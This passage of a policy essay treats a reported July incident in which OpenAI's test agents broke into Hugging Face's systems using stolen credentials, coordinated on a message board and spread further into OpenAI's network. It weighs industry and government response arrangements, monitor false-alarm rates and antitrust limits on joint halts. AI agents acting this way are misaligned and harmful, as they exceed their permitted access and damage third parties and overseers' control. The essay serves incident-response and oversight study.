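| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved, finding one further version on the 29th |

Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing where it came from. It removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies' teams made contact.

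The safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. It tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack, but the filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that it would have expected to take days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders greater access to its models.

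OpenAI had help from several firms. JFrog, which makes the software OpenAI used for the internal service, reproduced the flaws the agents had found and checked the repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's main findings. But in describing its response, OpenAI named no other AI developer among those that helped.

It isn't certain how much the defenders contributed to the containment. Wijk and colleagues found that activity directed at Hugging Face had fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The attack may therefore have already been fading when Hugging Face expelled the agents.

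The case was also easier to contain than a failure among many companies' agents would be, because OpenAI ran all the agents known to have taken part and could have stopped them by itself. Even so, OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to realise that its agents were probably behind it.

### Enough time, but too little knowledge

In *AI financial crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Knight Capital's faulty software did all its damage in 45 minutes. Nobody could assemble a consortium like those of 1907 or 1998 before the damage was done.

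The July attack was slower. Hugging Face's later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or fewer than three a minute on average, though some came in faster bursts. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, nearly as long as the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management took to agree on a rescue. That left enough time to telephone for help, if anyone had known whom to call.

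OpenAI had known since late June that agents were misbehaving in its own network, but it did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face, which was aware of the attack but not whose agents were responsible. The two companies were in touch on 17 July but did not connect the events until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

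If the companies had compared this evidence on the 17th, they might have identified the agents three days earlier, though it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server's name. By the 17th it was too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before agents broke further into its own systems on the 19th. Long-Term Capital Management's lenders had a similar problem in 1998.

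Labels that identify an agent and its operator, as Chan and colleagues propose, would speed up this search. They would work best for agents that malfunction openly. An agent using stolen credentials is already impersonating someone else, so a service would have to require a label that is hard to forge.

For faster failures, companies would have to agree beforehand on automatic responses. Danielsson and Uthemann have suggested something similar for central banks, with emergency lending that starts when a preset condition is met. For AI agents, the difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 1,010 sessions, 99% of them harmless. Customers might tolerate the nuisance of having those sessions stopped, but if each alarm shut down the whole model,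 the model would hardly ever run.

Developers can also gain time by limiting what agents can reach. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) calls a system of agents "permeable" if its dealings pass easily into the human economy. A less permeable system gives people more time to notice a mistake before it does harm outside the system. But companies cannot rely on isolation alone, since OpenAI thought its tests had this protection.

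### Who belongs to the group

AI developers already have an association that might organise a response, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, by February 2026 they had exchanged collections of prompts that defeat models' safeguards, better safety procedures, and information about security flaws.

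The agreement's current terms let recipients use shared information to prepare for incidents, but they don't create a joint response team. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a response led by the affected developer's staff, who may call on lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or bodies for the sector concerned. The Forum says the agreement has already made its members' models safer, but it hasn't published examples that outsiders could check.

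Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, and neither are developers such as xAI and DeepSeek. They are outsiders, as New York's trust companies were in 1907. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. This would still leave out most companies that agents might attack, even though a victim is often the first to know that something is wrong.

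Open-weight models are harder to contain. The July agents needed OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down. If an attacker had been running a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer could have halted it. At first, Hugging Face did not know which kind of attacker it faced.

Project Glasswing is larger but has a different purpose. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let companies search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in June the company invited about 150 more organisations,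 which must meet security requirements. Repairing flaws leaves agents with fewer ways to cause harm, but it doesn't commit the partners to act together once an attack begins.

The attack on Hugging Face led to further proposals. On 4 August, more than 120 organisations in an alliance convened by Nvidia published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would let companies report incidents and near misses in confidence and would notify affected organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because there may be no specific flaw to repair when an agent behaves badly.

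SAFE is closer than the other arrangements to what Hugging Face lacked in July, because it would include victims as well as developers. But its backers want it to focus on learning from incidents, and it would need staff on call at all hours to help during one.

Government guidance is also voluntary so far. In October, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies published ten practices for preparing for and responding to rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The White House and several AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. None of these arrangements appears to let one developer halt another's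 agents or to require anyone to lend computing capacity.

### When the rescuers have the same fault

A rescue needs at least one firm that can still operate. Business agents depend on so few model developers and cloud companies that one fault could disable both the firm in trouble and the firms that might help it.

A second supplier is a reliable backup only if it doesn't depend on the same things as the first. Suppose a developer's service fails and two rivals could replace it. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of being down that day, the chance that both are down is 0.25%. But if 40% of such failures start at a cloud company that all three use, the chance that both rivals are down too is at least 40%, which is 160 times as high.

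Copies of one model can also behave alike. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran the same internal research model, and most of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active during the main part of the attack on the message board the agents had set up, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. The agents were reading one another's messages, so this doesn't show that each would have attacked by itself. But it does show that having many agents gives a company little protection if they all respond to the same message in the same way.

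The investigation had a similar problem, because Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read and used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies, but could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also thought it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Hugging Face avoided this risk by running another developer's model on its own machines. It did so because of the safety filters, and did not yet know which model had attacked it.

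A consortium of developers would therefore need some variety in its models, suppliers and tools. A shared fault could leave no developer able to help the others, whatever they had promised, just as a common shock can in Leitner's model of linked banks. This requirement is more demanding than in 1998, when creditors with similar losses could all still pay.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, but exchanging warnings seldom does so. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum still built legal and technical safeguards for its exchange, and it lets members use what they learn only for safety and security. Without such limits, a company could use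 what it learned about a rival's unreleased model to change its own commercial plans.

An agreement to cut off a customer or withdraw a product is riskier, because competitors would be deciding together what to sell and to whom. A safety motive may not be enough of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

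A court would probably distinguish an hour's halt to agents that are breaking into a hospital's systems from a permanent ban on price competition. But this is an inference from older law, and a company's lawyers may need more than an hour to review it. Developers could reduce the legal risk by sharing the same warning and deciding separately whether to suspend their agents. A complete halt would then take longer, since one developer might wait to see what the others did.

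Congress could instead exempt emergency halts from antitrust law, or let an official order them. Officials might overlook a breach, as they did with small-denomination certificates in 1893, but relying on this would be unwise.

### Who would pay for a halt

A developer may need little persuasion to replace a competitor's lost service, because it can gain customers and make money. Investors similarly competed to put money into Knight Capital. But if a developer halts its own agents, it loses revenue and angers customers whose agents were working properly, while most of the benefit may go to others.

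Suppose five developers' agents are together about to cause 100 units of harm, which can be prevented only if all five developers halt their agents. Halting costs each developer 10 units. If each would otherwise bear 4 units of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, halting costs the developers 50 in total and saves them only 20. It would spare everyone else the other 80, but the developers are better off letting the harm happen, even if none of them free-rides.

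The creditors of 1998 had more reason to pay, because they would have borne much of the loss themselves. When AI agents fail, the developer's customers often bear the loss, and other victims may have no contract with the developer. If the law made the five developers pay 60 of the harm instead of 20, a joint halt would save them 10 more than it cost. No developer could leave the halt to the others, because one refusal would ruin the plan.

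Even without a change in the law, AI developers have some reasons to cooperate. A serious attack by one company's agents could lead to strict rules for all of them, and each may later need the others' help. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In late August, both companies and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter calling for a "collective response" to AI-enabled attacks. The signatories asked developers for "significant funding" but named no amounts.

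Anthropic's spending on Project Glasswing is better evidence that a developer will pay for other companies' security. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because they pay for use of its own model, and they may bring it customers. The spending is weaker evidence that a developer would switch off a profitable product to protect an unrelated company.

### The best case for a joint group

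A private group would be most useful if it limited itself to a few easy tasks. A victim could send all developers the credentials and server names found in an attack, and ask each developer whether any matched its own agents. Developers could approve trusted defenders beforehand, so that safety filters would not block them in an emergency. They could also decide which customers should have priority for spare capacity in an outage.

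The first two would have helped Hugging Face in July, and neither requires a company to halt a competitor's agents. They are also cheap enough that free riding would matter less. Suppose six developers each spend $5,000 to check a victim's evidence, and one check in 50 produces a match that prevents $10 million of damage. Together, the developers would spend $1.5 million per match. No group has run such a service, so these figures are only an illustration, but the service would still be worthwhile at three times the cost.

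The group would have to let members report mistakes without making all of them public. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. AI companies could keep some technical details among themselves, as New York's clearinghouse did with its members' figures during a panic. But secrecy would be harmful if it kept a victim from learning whose agents had attacked it.

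### The best case against

OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack before anyone outside the company could have helped. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to the tests and let them continue. On 5 July, they found a much more serious problem, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI also had an automatic reviewer that might have caught the agents. It uses the reviewer to check agents' actions in its commercial products, but had not applied it to these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had missed what its agents were doing despite having this tool and full access to them. Its competitors, who could see far less, would probably not have done better, and each company might have done more good by spending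 time on its own monitoring than on a joint group.

Members of a group might become less careful if they expected others to find their mistakes. After 1873, New York's cautious banks made this complaint about pooled reserves. And if the group gained the power to cut off agents, a few large developers could decide which smaller companies stayed in business during an emergency. The Pujo committee had a similar worry about the bankers who organised the rescues of 1907.

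These objections are strongest against a private group that promises to stop attacks, and weaker against one that helps a victim find the company responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to do that after the attack became public. If agents from several companies were involved, the search would be harder and more valuable, because no company would have a reason to stop its agents until it knew they were taking part.
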